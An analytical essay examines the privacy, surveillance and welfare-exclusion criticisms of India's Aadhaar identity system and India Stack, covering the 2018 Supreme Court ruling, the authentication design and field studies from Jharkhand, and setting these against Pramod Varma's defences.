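# Criticisms of Aadhaar and India Stack as a Basis for AI, and Pramod Varma's Replies

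## What Aadhaar is and what the Supreme Court decided in 2018

Aadhaar is India's national identity system, run by a public body, the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI). Each resident who enrols receives a twelve-digit number linked to their fingerprints, iris scans, photograph and a few personal details. According to *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (Agrawal, Singh and colleagues, 2020), the government launched Aadhaar in 2009 to stop leakage in welfare delivery and to direct public services to the people entitled to them. By 2018 more than 1.1 billion people had enrolled.

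India Stack is a group of public systems developed around Aadhaar. Its identity layer confirms who a person is and can pass verified details to a bank or agency. A signature service, eSign, lets Aadhaar holders sign documents online, and DigiLocker gives people digital copies of their official papers. The Unified Payments Interface moves money between accounts at different banks. The newest layer, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), lets a person instruct one institution to send her records to another, such as a bank to a lender. Governments and development agencies now call such systems digital public infrastructure. Agrawal and colleagues describe the original idea more narrowly, as a set of software interfaces through which public and private bodies could query the Aadhaar database. The courts later found querying by private bodies the most problematic part.

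Pramod Varma was chief architect of both Aadhaar and India Stack. The Carnegie Endowment's profile *Pramod Varma* lists him as chief technology officer of the EkStep Foundation, an education technology non-profit, and as co-chair of the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure, which helps other countries build similar systems. Critics argue that Aadhaar and India Stack enable surveillance, shut poor people out of welfare and concentrate power in the state, and that AI built on them will have the same faults. Varma and his collaborators reply that the systems hold little data, leave it where it was collected and give people control over it. Much of this argument first went before the Supreme Court of India.

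### Enrolment, authentication and seeding

To enrol, a person gives her name, date of birth, gender and address, and may add a phone number and email address. An operator, who may work for a private company, photographs her and scans her fingers and irises. The enrolment software encrypts the record and sends it to UIDAI's central repository. UIDAI compares the new biometrics with those it already holds and rejects anyone who has enrolled before. The Aadhaar Act bars UIDAI from collecting data on a person's religion, caste, tribe, ethnicity, language, income, medical history or benefits received.

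Authentication happens afterwards, each time someone has to prove who she is. For example, a shop that sells subsidised grain sends her number and a new fingerprint scan, through a licensed intermediary, to UIDAI, which answers yes or no. UIDAI also logs codes identifying the agency that made the request, the intermediary and the device. No two scans of a finger are identical, so the software checks whether the new scan is close enough to the old one, and it sometimes rejects the right person.

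Seeding means writing Aadhaar numbers into other databases, such as ration rolls or bank records. It lets an agency detect when one person draws two rations. But because the same number appears in each seeded database, anyone with access to several of them could use it to link a person's records.

### Two judgments with one name

For its first seven years, Aadhaar operated under a government notification of January 2009 rather than a statute. K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged it in 2012, and over 30 petitions eventually reached the Supreme Court. To rule on them, the court first had to decide whether the Constitution protects privacy at all, and it sent that question to a bench of nine judges.

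In August 2017 the nine judges ruled unanimously that privacy is "an intrinsic part of the right to life and personal liberty", in an order that the digital-rights group EFF reproduced. They also set three conditions for any intrusion on privacy: a law must authorise it, it must serve a legitimate aim of the state, and it must be proportionate to that aim. They did not decide whether Aadhaar was lawful.

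Five judges of the Supreme Court of India then applied those conditions to Aadhaar in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India*, decided on 26 September 2018. Justice A. K. Sikri wrote for himself and two others. Justice Ashok Bhushan wrote separately and agreed with them on most points. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented. The Court upheld the 2016 Aadhaar Act by four votes to one but struck down parts of it.

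### How the majority applied the proportionality test

The three judges in the majority reviewed the law by asking whether it was just, fair and reasonable, a milder standard than "strict scrutiny", which is the most demanding. They then assessed the law's proportionality in four stages.

The law must have a legitimate goal. The goal here was to get welfare to the people entitled to it, and the majority noted that the petitioners did not seriously dispute that this was legitimate.

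The measure must be a suitable means to that goal. The Attorney General listed official reports of fraud in the welfare schemes. Government auditors had found 19.3 million bogus ration cards in 13 states, and a 2005 Planning Commission study estimated that 16.67 per cent of the grain was lost through "ghost" cards. Most of this evidence predates Aadhaar. It shows that the schemes leaked, but not that fingerprints would stop the leaks. A 2012 cost-benefit study on the same list put the loss in the rural jobs programme at about 12 per cent. It assumed that Aadhaar-linked bank accounts would recover 5 points of that loss and that automating the attendance registers would recover the other 7.

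There must be no less restrictive alternative that works equally well. A privacy challenge usually has its best chance on this requirement. The three judges dealt with it briefly in their conclusions, where they found no such alternative.

Finally, the measure must not burden the right-holder out of proportion to its benefit. The Supreme Court of India's majority weighed a person's privacy against the same person's claim to food, work and a pension, and found both rights rooted in human dignity. The judges held that the claim to welfare outweighed privacy because UIDAI collected only minimal data and did not record people's movements. They added that the state may not take away a person's liberty in exchange for feeding her.

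That last step depends entirely on the data being minimal, and the majority relied heavily on UIDAI to establish this. UIDAI's chief executive, Ajay Bhushan Pandey, gave the court a PowerPoint presentation and answered questions from the petitioners. The judgment cites his slides by number. The judges accepted from the slides that UIDAI never learns the purpose of an authentication, that it receives neither the IP address nor the GPS position of the device, and that the rules forbid anyone to merge the separate stores of data. They concluded that it is "very difficult to create profile of a person" from the biometric and demographic data in the central repository. That may well be right, but it covers only the central repository, and the petitioners were at least as worried about the seeded databases outside it.

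### Exclusion as a disputed fact

The petitioners also argued that a system which sometimes rejects the right person will deny food to people who qualify for it. UIDAI put its biometric accuracy at 99.76 per cent. The petitioners took the figure as given and calculated that a failure rate of 0.232 per cent, across everyone enrolled, came to 2.76 million people. (The two percentages do not quite add up to 100, and the judgment uses both.)

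The majority used the same figure to defend Aadhaar, reasoning that shelving it would make 99.76 per cent of beneficiaries suffer for the sake of the rest. This argument is weak because the figure measures the accuracy of fingerprint matching, not the share of people who receive food. Someone whose scan fails once may succeed on the second try, while someone with worn fingertips may fail every month. Shelving Aadhaar also would not have left the other beneficiaries with nothing, since ration cards, though flawed, existed before it.

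The petitioners had also filed field studies of exclusion, which the government contested. The majority declined to strike down an Act of Parliament on the basis of a "disputed question of facts" and studies whose credibility nobody had tested. In the original 567-page text, where one would expect a discussion of those studies, there is a leftover drafting note, "TO DICTATE FURTHER", followed by the bare heading "Studies on exclusion".

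The majority accepted the Attorney General's assurance that no deserving person would lose a benefit because authentication had failed, and made no finding of its own on this point. It told the government to provide other ways of proving identity. Justice Bhushan conceded that a few people had been denied benefits because authentication failed, but he saw no evidence that denials had risen since the Act.

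### What survived and what fell

| Subject | What the majority did |
|---|---|
| Aadhaar for welfare (section 7) | Upheld it, but only for welfare-type benefits paid from the central government's main account; excluded earned pensions, school admission and entrance examinations |
| Link to income-tax numbers | Upheld it |
| Link to bank accounts | Struck it down as disproportionate, since the bank would freeze the account of anyone who did not comply |
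| Link to mobile SIM cards | Quashed it, because a departmental circular is not a law |
| Private use (section 57) | Struck down authentication by companies and individuals on the strength of a contract; confined "any purpose" to purposes backed by law |
| Authentication logs | Cut retention to six months and struck down the further five-year archive; disallowed the rule on transaction metadata in its existing form |
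| Disclosure for national security (section 33(2)) | Struck it down as written; invited a new version with a more senior official and preferably a judge |
| Disclosure by court order (section 33(1)) | Kept it, but gave the person concerned a right to be heard |
| Criminal complaints (section 47) | Left UIDAI's monopoly on filing them in place, but urged Parliament to let victims file too |
| Children | Required a parent's consent and allowed exit at adulthood |
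| Enrolments from 2009 to 2016 | Validated them |

Justice Bhushan disagreed with the other three about bank accounts and would have kept the link. He would also have left the national-security clause unchanged. His only objection to section 57 was that it allowed use by contract, and he thought a proper statute could authorise further uses if it passed the privacy test. The majority's wording leaves room for something similar. They saw no obvious problem with a person volunteering her Aadhaar card as proof of identity, and they said the courts could review any new law on the subject.

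In its reasoning on surveillance, the majority held that the petitioners' fears "stand assuaged" once these offending provisions were gone, and it pressed the government to enact a data protection law. The majority therefore did not find that Aadhaar was safe as its builders and Parliament had left it.

### Justice Chandrachud's dissent

Justice Chandrachud would have struck down the whole programme. His first ground was that the government had passed the Aadhaar Act as a "money bill", which needs no consent from the upper house of Parliament. The Constitution reserves this form for bills dealing only with taxation, public spending and related matters. The majority thought the welfare clause was the core of the Act and the rest was incidental to it. Chandrachud read "only" strictly, and in his view the Act did not qualify because it also created a regulator, criminal offences and an identity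 number usable for any purpose.

Chandrachud still considered the merits in his dissent. He accepted that the government had a legitimate aim, but held that it had not shown that something less intrusive than compulsory biometrics would fail. He therefore required the government to prove need, whereas the majority asked whether the petitioners had proved harm. This difference seems to me to decide most of the case, because the side with the burden of proof tends to lose when there is little evidence on record.

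His objections to the design were specific:

- UIDAI did not own the source code of the software that detects duplicate enrolments. It held a licence from a foreign company, L-1 Identity Solutions, and its contract had given that company access to residents' personal information without their consent.
- UIDAI ran the programme, investigated breaches and handled complaints against itself, with no independent regulator above it.
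- Seeding turned the number into a bridge between separate stores of data, from which someone with access could reconstruct a person's life.
- The logs made it possible to find where a person had authenticated over the previous five years.

The majority's six-month limit goes some way to meet the last of these. It does nothing about seeding.

Relying on the government's own Economic Survey of 2016–17 and the research studies, he found serious instances of eligible people losing benefits. He wrote that constitutional rights cannot depend on "algorithms or probabilities". He would have frozen the existing data for a year and had it destroyed if Parliament had not passed a new law meeting his objections by then. He agreed with the majority that the bank link, the SIM link and private use under section 57 were invalid.

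The majority and the dissent disagree about what the software does. The majority accepted that UIDAI receives no IP address with an authentication request, while Chandrachud held that the transaction metadata makes it easy to trace a person's location through the IP address. An engineer with access to the system could presumably have settled this quickly, but the judges relied on affidavits, slides and UIDAI's answers to questions. The 2018 judgment is conclusive on whether the Act was lawful, given the evidence filed, but it is much weaker evidence of how often authentication fails or what an insider could extract from the logs. This applies equally to critics who quote the dissent and defenders who quote the majority.

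### The law since 2018

Parliament soon restored some private use of Aadhaar. The Aadhaar and Other Laws (Amendment) Act of 2019 deleted section 57 but let banks and telecom companies authenticate customers who choose Aadhaar, as long as they accept other identification and do not refuse service to people without an Aadhaar number. Other bodies could authenticate people if an Act of Parliament permitted it, or if the central government prescribed the purpose "in the interest of State". The amendment also let individuals file some criminal complaints themselves. It raised the rank of the official who can order disclosure for national security from joint secretary to secretary, but did not require the involvement of a judge, which the Court's majority had wanted. S. G. Vombatkere, a retired army officer, and the campaigner Bezwada Wilson challenged the amendment, and the Supreme Court issued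 notice to the government in November 2019.

That same month another five-judge bench, in the *Rojer Mathew* case, doubted the majority's reasoning on money bills and referred the question to a larger bench. In January 2021 the court rejected petitions to review the 2018 judgment by four votes to one. Chandrachud, again the dissenter, thought the court should wait for the larger bench's answer before closing the case.

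In 2023 Parliament passed the data protection law that the majority had asked for, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act. The widest reopening of Aadhaar to private companies came through executive rules. In January 2025 the government amended its rules on "good governance" uses of Aadhaar, adding ease of living and better access to services to the list of permitted purposes. A private company can now apply through the relevant ministry to authenticate its customers, who must still consent. The government named hospitality, health care and e-commerce among the sectors it had in mind. In 2018 the majority had objected to private authentication based only on a contract. Companies can now rely on a statute and a set of rules, but the government can add to the list of purposes without going back to Parliament.

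## Whether the design prevents surveillance and central control

Varma's main defence of Aadhaar is that it holds too little data to be worth misusing. In Microsoft's *Digital Identity 02*, a 2023 podcast interview, he described it as probably the only identity system in the world with just four attributes: name, gender, address, and date of birth or age. He argued that collecting more data raises more questions and increases the duty to protect it. In *The UID pioneer thinks Aadhaar controversies miss the point* (2017), R. S. Sharma, UIDAI's first director general, recalled that his team rejected a strong suggestion to record place of birth. They also made the number random so that nobody could infer anything about its holder from the digits.

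Aadhaar has four compulsory demographic fields, but that count excludes the photograph, fingerprints and iris scans, which worry critics far more than an address does. It also excludes the log of authentications, which grows every day.

Varma also told Microsoft that Aadhaar came out of the Supreme Court "very successfully" because of "data minimalism, and very well-contained purpose". The judgment supports him on data minimalism, on which the majority relied heavily, but not on the well-contained purpose, because the judges imposed many of the limits themselves when they struck down the bank and SIM links and private use by contract. Aadhaar's builders had wanted it to have a much wider purpose. Nandan Nilekani, UIDAI's first chairman, told Ghoshal in *Nandan Nilekani*, a 2017 interview for the news site Quartz, that Aadhaar "always was meant to be a platform". In the podcast, Varma listed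 instant bank accounts and SIM cards among the things it made possible. *India Stack*, a 2019 article he co-wrote, is more frank and acknowledges that the court restricted mandatory use to subsidies, tax and other proportionate purposes with a basis in law.

### One authentication, step by step

UIDAI's *Aadhaar Authentication API Specification* (2019) sets out what passes between the parties. Take a woman who collects subsidised grain with her fingerprint.

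1. She gives the shopkeeper her Aadhaar number, or a substitute for it, and puts her finger on a reader that has its own registered code.
2. Software on the device packs the scan together with the time of capture, to the second, and encrypts the package for UIDAI to open.
3. The package goes to the agency responsible for the shop, say the state food department. The agency adds its own code, a code for any sub-agency, a transaction number and a flag confirming her consent. It signs the request and passes it through a licensed intermediary, over a private network, to UIDAI.
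4. UIDAI finds her record by the number, compares the scans and returns a signed "yes" or "no". With it come the time, the same transaction number and a token that stands for her at that agency.
5. If the answer is yes, the shopkeeper hands over the grain.

The agency and the intermediary must keep audit records of each request and reply, but nobody may store the fingerprint on the device or in a log file. The food department also records what the recipient collected. UIDAI keeps a separate log, but has been allowed to hold it for only six months since the 2018 ruling. Varma said there were 80 million authentications a day and 1.37 billion people enrolled. At that rate, six months of logs would contain about 14.6 billion entries, or roughly 11 per person. The five-year archive that the court struck down would have held more than 100 per person.

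UIDAI's claim that it never learns the purpose of an authentication is correct in the narrow sense that the request has no field for it. Varma and his co-authors present this omission as a feature of the design. But the request has a compulsory field for the sub-agency's code, which UIDAI explains in the specification allows "auditing and business intelligence". This code reveals the purpose if the sub-agency does only one thing.

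### What the log gives away

Sunil Abraham of the Centre for Internet and Society, a research group, took this objection further in *Is Aadhaar a Breach of Privacy?* (2017). He argued that anyone skilled with large data sets could easily guess what people were doing from the device codes and timestamps alone.

Suppose an analyst has three entries from UIDAI's log for one woman and a list of where each fingerprint reader is installed.

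| Log entry (invented) | Device list (invented) | What the analyst can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June, 08:12, reader D-4471, yes | Ration shop 112, Ward 6 | Where she collects grain, and so roughly where she lives |
| 11 June, 10:40, reader D-9035, yes | Tuberculosis clinic, district hospital | That she may be ill, and with what |
| 14 June, 15:05, reader D-1208, yes | Market branch of a cooperative bank | Where she keeps her money |

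None of these entries contains a purpose, an IP address or a GPS position, whose absence reassured the court's majority. The analyst could still be wrong, because the woman might be a nurse who signs in for work by fingerprint, but a month of weekday entries at nine o'clock would make that clear.

Working out where someone authenticated requires knowing where each reader is installed. UIDAI requires the reader's code with every biometric request, but the specification doesn't require the reader's location. The agency that installed the reader presumably knows it, so UIDAI would need either its own list or the agency's help. An investigator with access to both sets of records could easily match them. A person who authenticates with a one-time code sent to her phone leaves less evidence of her location, because those requests carry no reader code.

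UIDAI introduced registered readers because fraudsters had been storing scans and sending them again. Nilekani promised Ghoshal that the new devices would end this. Each reader has its own cryptographic identity, which is the identifier that Abraham objected to. The change therefore improved protection against fraud but also produced a better record of people's movements, though the trade-off may well be worth making. Shops with no signal add to that record too, because agencies can queue requests for up to 24 hours and each request still carries the time of the scan.

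Some critics think UIDAI should record why each person authenticates. Subhashis Banerjee and Subodh Sharma, two computer scientists, call the omission "self-imposed blindness" in *Privacy Concerns with Aadhaar* (2019). Without that record, an agency can obtain a person's fingerprint for one purpose and use the result for another. They cite the telecom company Airtel, whose licence to run Aadhaar identity checks UIDAI suspended in 2017 over misuse. They have a point, but so does Varma, because a central log that stated the purpose of every authentication would be far more dangerous in the wrong hands. Both concerns can be met only if someone other than UIDAI holds the record of purposes.

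### Seeding and the shared number

Someone who can read the databases seeded with Aadhaar numbers has little need for the log, because the shared number already links a person's records. *Crowdsensing and privacy in smart city applications* (Gaire, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) uses Aadhaar as a case study and points out that an outsider who links records this way can infer things that no single record contains.

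Nilekani replied that every database stays under its own law, with banking secrecy covering bank records and the Income Tax Act covering tax records. He said a shared number "doesn't mean anything, unless somebody shares across it", and the law forbids that. This is a reasonable defence of Aadhaar, but it rests on the law. The design still makes linking databases easy, so the protection depends on officials not doing it.

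UIDAI's founders disagreed on how closely to guard the Aadhaar number. In 2017, reports emerged that government websites had published the numbers of workers in the rural jobs programme. R. S. Sharma denied that this was a leak, arguing that the number is not private and that India's right-to-information law calls for lists of beneficiaries to be public. Nilekani, asked about similar exposures, said that publishing the number was illegal. If two lists containing Aadhaar numbers are online, anyone can use the numbers to match a person's records across them.

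UIDAI later reduced the problem with two substitutes for the Aadhaar number. The first is a virtual ID, a temporary 16-digit number that a person can give out and then revoke. The second is a token that UIDAI returns to the agency after each authentication, and UIDAI now tells agencies to seed their databases with it. The token is different for every agency, so two agencies that hold only tokens cannot match their lists by comparing them. Abraham had asked for something like this in 2017.

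Agencies may still be able to match records by name or phone number, and an agency that added the Aadhaar number to its records earlier may still have it. UIDAI can also trace every virtual ID and token back to one person. Agrawal and colleagues describe a stronger method, anonymous credentials, in which a person has a different pseudonym for each organisation, all derived from one master identity. The issuer uses a blind signature, which lets it sign a person's credential without seeing the contents. She can then prove to a bank what a ministry has certified about her, and the two could not link her records even if they colluded, unless she gave both of them the same phone number.

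UIDAI's most complete answer to the metadata objection is offline verification. A resident gives an agency a file or QR code that UIDAI has already signed, and the agency checks the signature itself. UIDAI receives no request, so it has nothing to log. This works only where the agency will accept a signed document, and perhaps a match with the photograph, instead of a live fingerprint check against the central repository.

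### Fingerprints that nobody can replace

Unlike a password, a fingerprint cannot be changed if it is stolen. Abraham and Sen (2016) raised this danger in *Govt Narrative on Aadhaar Has Not Changed in the Last Six Years*. Varma and his co-authors answer in *India Stack* that biometric data cannot leave the central repository, because the system has no function for releasing it. People can also lock their biometrics and unlock them briefly to authenticate.

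These measures protect the stored copy. But as Gaire and colleagues point out, biometrics are private but not secret, because people leave fingerprints on almost everything they touch and a good phone camera can capture an iris. A registered reader can prove which device made a scan, but that alone doesn't prove the finger was real. Locking biometrics helps more, at least for people who know about it and have a phone.

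The same study wrongly calculates that each person's biometrics match those of about 30,000 others. It multiplies a false-match rate of 0.0025 per cent by 1.2 billion people, but that rate applies to a search of the whole database, not to a comparison of two people. The study itself uses the rate correctly when it estimates 25 false matches per million enrolments. If everyone's biometrics matched those of 30,000 others, almost every new enrolment would have produced a false match.

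### A federated design with a central repository

Varma now presents Aadhaar as one example of digital public infrastructure (DPI). The Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure's *Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) Thinking*, a slide deck from the body that he co-chairs, lists five principles of technical design:

- interoperability through open specifications
- minimal, reusable building blocks instead of end-to-end solutions
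- innovation by both public and private bodies, with several ways for people to get access
- a federated and decentralised structure, which prefers to leave data where someone collected it
- security and privacy by design

According to the slides, DPI is "not about centralization", and monolithic central systems go against good design.

The central repository at Aadhaar's core is not federated, because UIDAI can check new applicants for duplicates most simply when all the records are in one place. In 2019, Varma and his co-authors limited their claim of a federated model to Aadhaar "during use". The tax department, for instance, uses Aadhaar to weed out duplicate taxpayers, but its tax numbers do not go into the central repository. Departments thus keep the data they collect about what people do, while the data that identifies people is held centrally.

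Even so, every online authentication passes through UIDAI, although detecting duplicates only requires UIDAI to compare a person with everyone else when she enrols. Abraham proposed smart cards with PINs for everyday checks, so that nobody could identify a person without her cooperation. The government could then destroy the biometric database, as Britain did with its own in 2010. But it would then lose its means of catching new duplicates, a problem Abraham does not discuss.

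Defenders also answer that identity is only one thin layer. Varma told Microsoft that his team was building "one tiny Lego block" and that others built the house. In *Give Me a Database and I Will Raise the Nation-State* (2019), an ethnographic study of Aadhaar's designers, Ranjit Singh found that they used a similar image, an hourglass. The number and its authentication service form the narrow waist, with biometric devices below and applications above. But the designers also believed that this thin layer let them control everything above and below it, because they set the terms for connecting to it. UIDAI's documents describe Aadhaar as a "root identity" from which other identities, such as ration cards, could eventually derive.

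Control is a separate problem from surveillance, and data minimisation does little to limit it. Mayrhofer, Roland and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* that the operator of a central database can always eavesdrop on its data, alter it or deny its use. Even if UIDAI held only a number and a fingerprint for each person, it could still stop someone from proving who she is.

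Mayrhofer and colleagues propose giving each person a "personal identity agent", a program that stores her credentials on her phone, a home server or a cloud service of her choice and releases only what a transaction needs. Daily transactions would no longer go through a central operator, though governments would still issue the credentials. The system is far from ready to serve a billion people. The prototype takes a few seconds per transaction, most people lack the skill to run such a service securely, and the researchers have not yet formally verified that it meets its privacy goals. Smart cards are simpler, but Mayrhofer and colleagues note that someone who loses her card loses access to services. Varma's central design avoids this problem because people can authenticate with their fingerprints.

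### What only an audit could settle

Critics can analyse Aadhaar this closely partly because UIDAI published its specifications. Nilekani complained to Ghoshal that the project was "getting penalised because it has been so open". An outsider can use the specifications to work out what someone with access to the log could infer, but cannot find out whether UIDAI keeps a list of reader locations, who has searched the log, whether old entries really disappear after six months, or whether the software in the data centre matches the specification.

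UIDAI's assurances cannot settle these questions. A 2017 Carnegie Endowment article argued that a body that both holds the data and regulates its protection has little incentive to report a breach, since any breach challenges its authority. Agrawal and colleagues consider insiders the biggest threat to privacy in public databases, and encryption gives little protection when the authority that holds the data also holds the keys. In January 2018 a journalist paid 500 rupees, about eight dollars, for access to personal data in Aadhaar. Gaire and colleagues trace that access to an enrolment centre, which suggests that the weak point was control over who could log in, not the cryptography.

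In *Privacy and Security of Aadhaar* (2017), Shweta Agrawal, Banerjee and Sharma called for an independent third party to act as an online auditor. In a companion article for the news site The Wire, they wrote that the auditor would check that each program does what its specification describes, then sign and seal the approved version. The auditor would also keep checking that nobody had tampered with the program while it ran. An independent body would hold the encryption keys. They thought that such methods could protect people "for practical purposes if not provably". The later architecture of Agrawal and colleagues makes it clearer that the regulator must not collude with the body that holds the data, and that the secure hardware that might enforce the seal has proved open to serious attacks.

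India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, has reviewed how UIDAI administers Aadhaar, but this was not the continuous check on running software that the computer scientists wanted. CAG (2021) found that UIDAI had not verified the infrastructure and technical support of the agencies that request authentications or the intermediaries that carry the requests. The requesting agencies hold the records that show what each authentication was for.

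## Who is shut out, and how Varma answers

The Supreme Court's majority treated exclusion as a disputed question of fact. Much of the dispute concerns Jharkhand, a poor eastern state, and the Public Distribution System, which sells subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local ration shops. The economist Jean Drèze reports in *Aadhaar or else* (2017) that Jharkhand first made fingerprint checks compulsory in the ration shops of Ranchi district in August 2016, and that by June 2017 about 80 per cent of the state's shops required them.

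### Where a claim can fail

A family can lose its grain rations even before any fingerprint check, because its members first need Aadhaar numbers. *State of Aadhaar* (Totapally, Sonderegger et al., 2019) estimated that 102 million people had no number, including 75 million children. Thirty per cent of homeless people lacked one, as did 90 per cent of residents in Assam, where a controversy over immigrants from Bangladesh had delayed enrolment. In *Aadhaar* (2019), the economist Reetika Khera describes Kapil Paikra, who had been bedridden since a road accident in 2009 and could not get to an enrolment centre. "Can I carry his bed to the Aadhaar enrolment centre?" his wife asked. His rations stopped because he had not submitted an Aadhaar number.

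Someone who has an Aadhaar number must then get it added to the ration-card database, and the details in the two records have to match. The Wire (2017) reported on a five-year-old girl in Jharkhand who was listed as Sundari on her ration card but by her school name, Neelamani Kumari, on her Aadhaar card. Although her fingerprints matched and the dealer had known the family for years, he cut her share from their ration, saying he was "just following the rules".

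Fingerprint checks at the shop may fail, most often for old people and for labourers with worn fingertips. The machine also needs electricity, a signal and a working server, and people whose dealer has no connection must come back another day. Some people cannot get to the shop at all. Khera mentions Olasi Hansda, who lives alone and can barely move about. She had every document, including Aadhaar, but the system required her to appear in person.

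Finally, officials can delete a household from the list. On 27 March 2017 Jharkhand's chief secretary declared that ration cards without a linked Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April. The state called the cancelled cards fake and at different times gave totals ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million. Drèze reported that checks in three blocks (subdivisions of a district) found that most of the cardholders he was concerned with were alive and eligible. One cancelled card belonged to the family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old who died after prolonged hunger that September. In *Aadhaar Failures* (2019), Khera counts 42 hunger-related deaths since 2017 that she and other activists attribute to compulsory Aadhaar. This count cannot show how many of these people would have lived under the old system, but cancelling a ration card could plausibly cause hunger in a household with nothing else.

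### A survey and an experiment in Jharkhand

In June 2017 Drèze, Khera and a group of student volunteers surveyed 890 randomly selected households in 32 villages across eight districts of Jharkhand. They asked what each household had received in May and what it had received before the biometric system arrived. The Wire reported an initial finding that 10 to 15 per cent of people had been left out. Kotwal and Ramaswami, in *Aadhaar that doesn't exclude*, cite a later estimate, from the same survey, of up to 20 per cent in areas where every sale required a fingerprint.

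The survey found no offsetting gain. Dealers kept about 7 per cent of people's rations both before and after the change. A fingerprint reader records who came to the shop but not how much they received, so it does not stop a dealer from handing over 23 kg instead of 25. Drèze and his co-authors called the reform "pain without gain". Their sample was small, it came from one state in the first months of a hurried change, and it relied on people's memory of earlier rations.

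Three other economists, Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, tested the same requirement in a randomised experiment. In Jharkhand, 87 of 132 blocks, chosen at random, introduced fingerprint checks first, while the other 45 kept the old system until May 2017. Differences between the two groups are therefore good evidence of what the checks did. The checks increased exclusion and the cost of collecting a ration, especially for vulnerable people, and did not reduce theft. A 2020 version of the paper estimated that people who had not linked an ID beforehand lost 10 per cent of their benefits.

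Drèze, Khera and Somanchi help explain this in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, using a figure from the experiment. About 20 per cent of the grain went missing in the comparison blocks, but at most 3 per cent of ration cards were fake, so there was little identity fraud for fingerprint checks to detect.

The two teams disagree about what happened next. In July 2017 Jharkhand began "reconciliation", which used the new digital records to adjust each dealer's supply. If the records showed that a dealer had not handed out 20 kg one month, the state would send him 20 kg less the next. The state also counted grain left over from earlier months. On paper the average dealer in the first 87 blocks held 7.7 tonnes, about a month's supply, but many had already sold it. In the first month an additional 1.6 million people in those blocks, 13 per cent of beneficiaries there, received nothing. The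 state abandoned the policy within four months and brought it back in August 2018.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, conclude that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. Drèze and colleagues reply that 49 per cent of the cut in supply came out of cardholders' rations, and that the rest was mostly a one-off recovery of grain stolen earlier. Muralidharan and his colleagues think reconciliation could have worked without hurting anyone if dealers had not had to account for that earlier grain. That may be true, but it is an extrapolation, and the randomisation offers much less help in judging reconciliation because it reached both groups of blocks at the same time. The two teams agree about the fingerprint requirement by itself.

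### Why the national figures are lower

*State of Aadhaar* gives a much milder picture of exclusion. Dalberg, a consultancy, carried out the study with money from Omidyar Network India, which funds digital identity projects. Between May and September 2019, its interviewers gave a ten-minute questionnaire to 147,868 households across India and a 45-minute one to 19,209. The study's figures differ from Jharkhand's partly because they count different things.

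| What the study counted | Where and when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion where every sale needed a fingerprint (Drèze and colleagues) | Jharkhand, 2017 | Up to 20% |
| Additional beneficiaries who got no grain in the first month of reconciliation (Muralidharan and colleagues) | Jharkhand, July 2017 | 13% |
| People using biometrics whose first attempt failed (Totapally and colleagues) | India, 2019 | 27% |
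| Ration users whose biometric check failed on their last visit (Totapally and colleagues) | India, 2019 | 5% |
| Ration users whose check failed on their last visit and who got no grain (Totapally and colleagues) | India, 2019 | 1.5% |
| People who could not get, or who lost, a ration card, job card or pension because of Aadhaar (Totapally and colleagues) | India, 2019 | 2.5% |
| People who lost a welfare service they once had because of Aadhaar (Totapally and colleagues) | India, 2019 | 0.8% |

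The 27 per cent figure includes everyone who succeeded on a second or third try. The 2.5 and 0.8 per cent figures are shares of all respondents, including people who had never needed a ration card. They do not count people who kept their cards but went without grain for a month. Jharkhand in 2017 was an unusually bad case, with weak connectivity and a new system.

The national survey also relied on respondents to say why they had not received benefits. Nineteen per cent of pensioners had not received their last expected payment. Only 0.5 per cent blamed Aadhaar, but most could not name any reason, and pensioners can't tell from a missed payment whether the cause was a seeding error or a lack of funds. The survey could also have overstated exclusion, since nobody checked whether the people who reported it were eligible.

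Large figures from single states need similar care. Business Standard's *PDS focus should be on people, not fingerprints* reported that over 25 per cent of cardholders in Rajasthan had been unable to get rations since the state made biometrics compulsory in September 2016. But in the national survey, 22 per cent of ration users got nothing on their last attempt, for whatever reason, so Aadhaar can hardly explain all of Rajasthan's 25 per cent. Stronger evidence is that another 500,000 families went without rations in April and May 2017, after the state removed the manual override that shops could use when a fingerprint failed.

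The same confusion arises with failure rates. At the 80 million authentications a day that Varma cited, a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 800,000 failed attempts a day, but we cannot tell from this how many people were excluded. 800,000 people might each have failed once and succeeded a minute later, so that nobody was excluded, or 200,000 people might each have failed four times and gone home without grain. Nor can the daily figure be multiplied by 30 to count the people excluded in a month, because the same people may fail repeatedly.

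The one per cent failure rate is an assumption, and it may be far too low for welfare. Khera cites a 2018 news report that UIDAI had admitted a 12 per cent failure rate for government services. Even an exact rate would leave out the bedridden man and the family with the cancelled card, because neither reaches the scanner. UIDAI could learn more from its log by counting the people who fail and do not succeed later in the month, but someone at the shop would still have to find out whether they got their grain.

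### Records that drift apart

More recent field evidence concerns paperwork more than fingerprints. LibTech India's *Aadhaar, Digital Rights and Welfare Delivery* (2026) records a two-day meeting in Ranchi in April 2026, where the group's researchers presented case studies and surveys of 100 people over three months. Much of this work was done around a busy Aadhaar service centre, where people tend to go because something is wrong, so the findings cannot update the national rates from 2019.

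In one village in Andhra Pradesh, 40 children had no Aadhaar numbers because their births were registered late, so they could not get the new national student ID. A worker on the rural jobs programme had a job card rejected repeatedly because an Aadhaar record listed the wrong gender. Elsewhere in the state, a mother and child had their Aadhaar suspended after mismatched documents and a missed biometric update at the age of five. Drèze called such problems the "Perpetual Aadhaar Alignment Problem". Each new link creates another pair of records that must agree, and names, addresses and fingerprints change. The 2019 survey had already found that a third of people who tried to update their details found it difficult and that one in five failed.

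Niraj Kumar, who directs UIDAI's regional office in Ranchi, answered the critics at the meeting. He said that every rupee of welfare now reaches the right person, that many problems come from people not knowing the procedures, and that looser rules would create more trouble. But he acknowledged that linking existing entitlements such as wages and education to Aadhaar creates barriers, which is close to what the critics have been saying since 2017.

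### Samagra Vedika: deletion by algorithm

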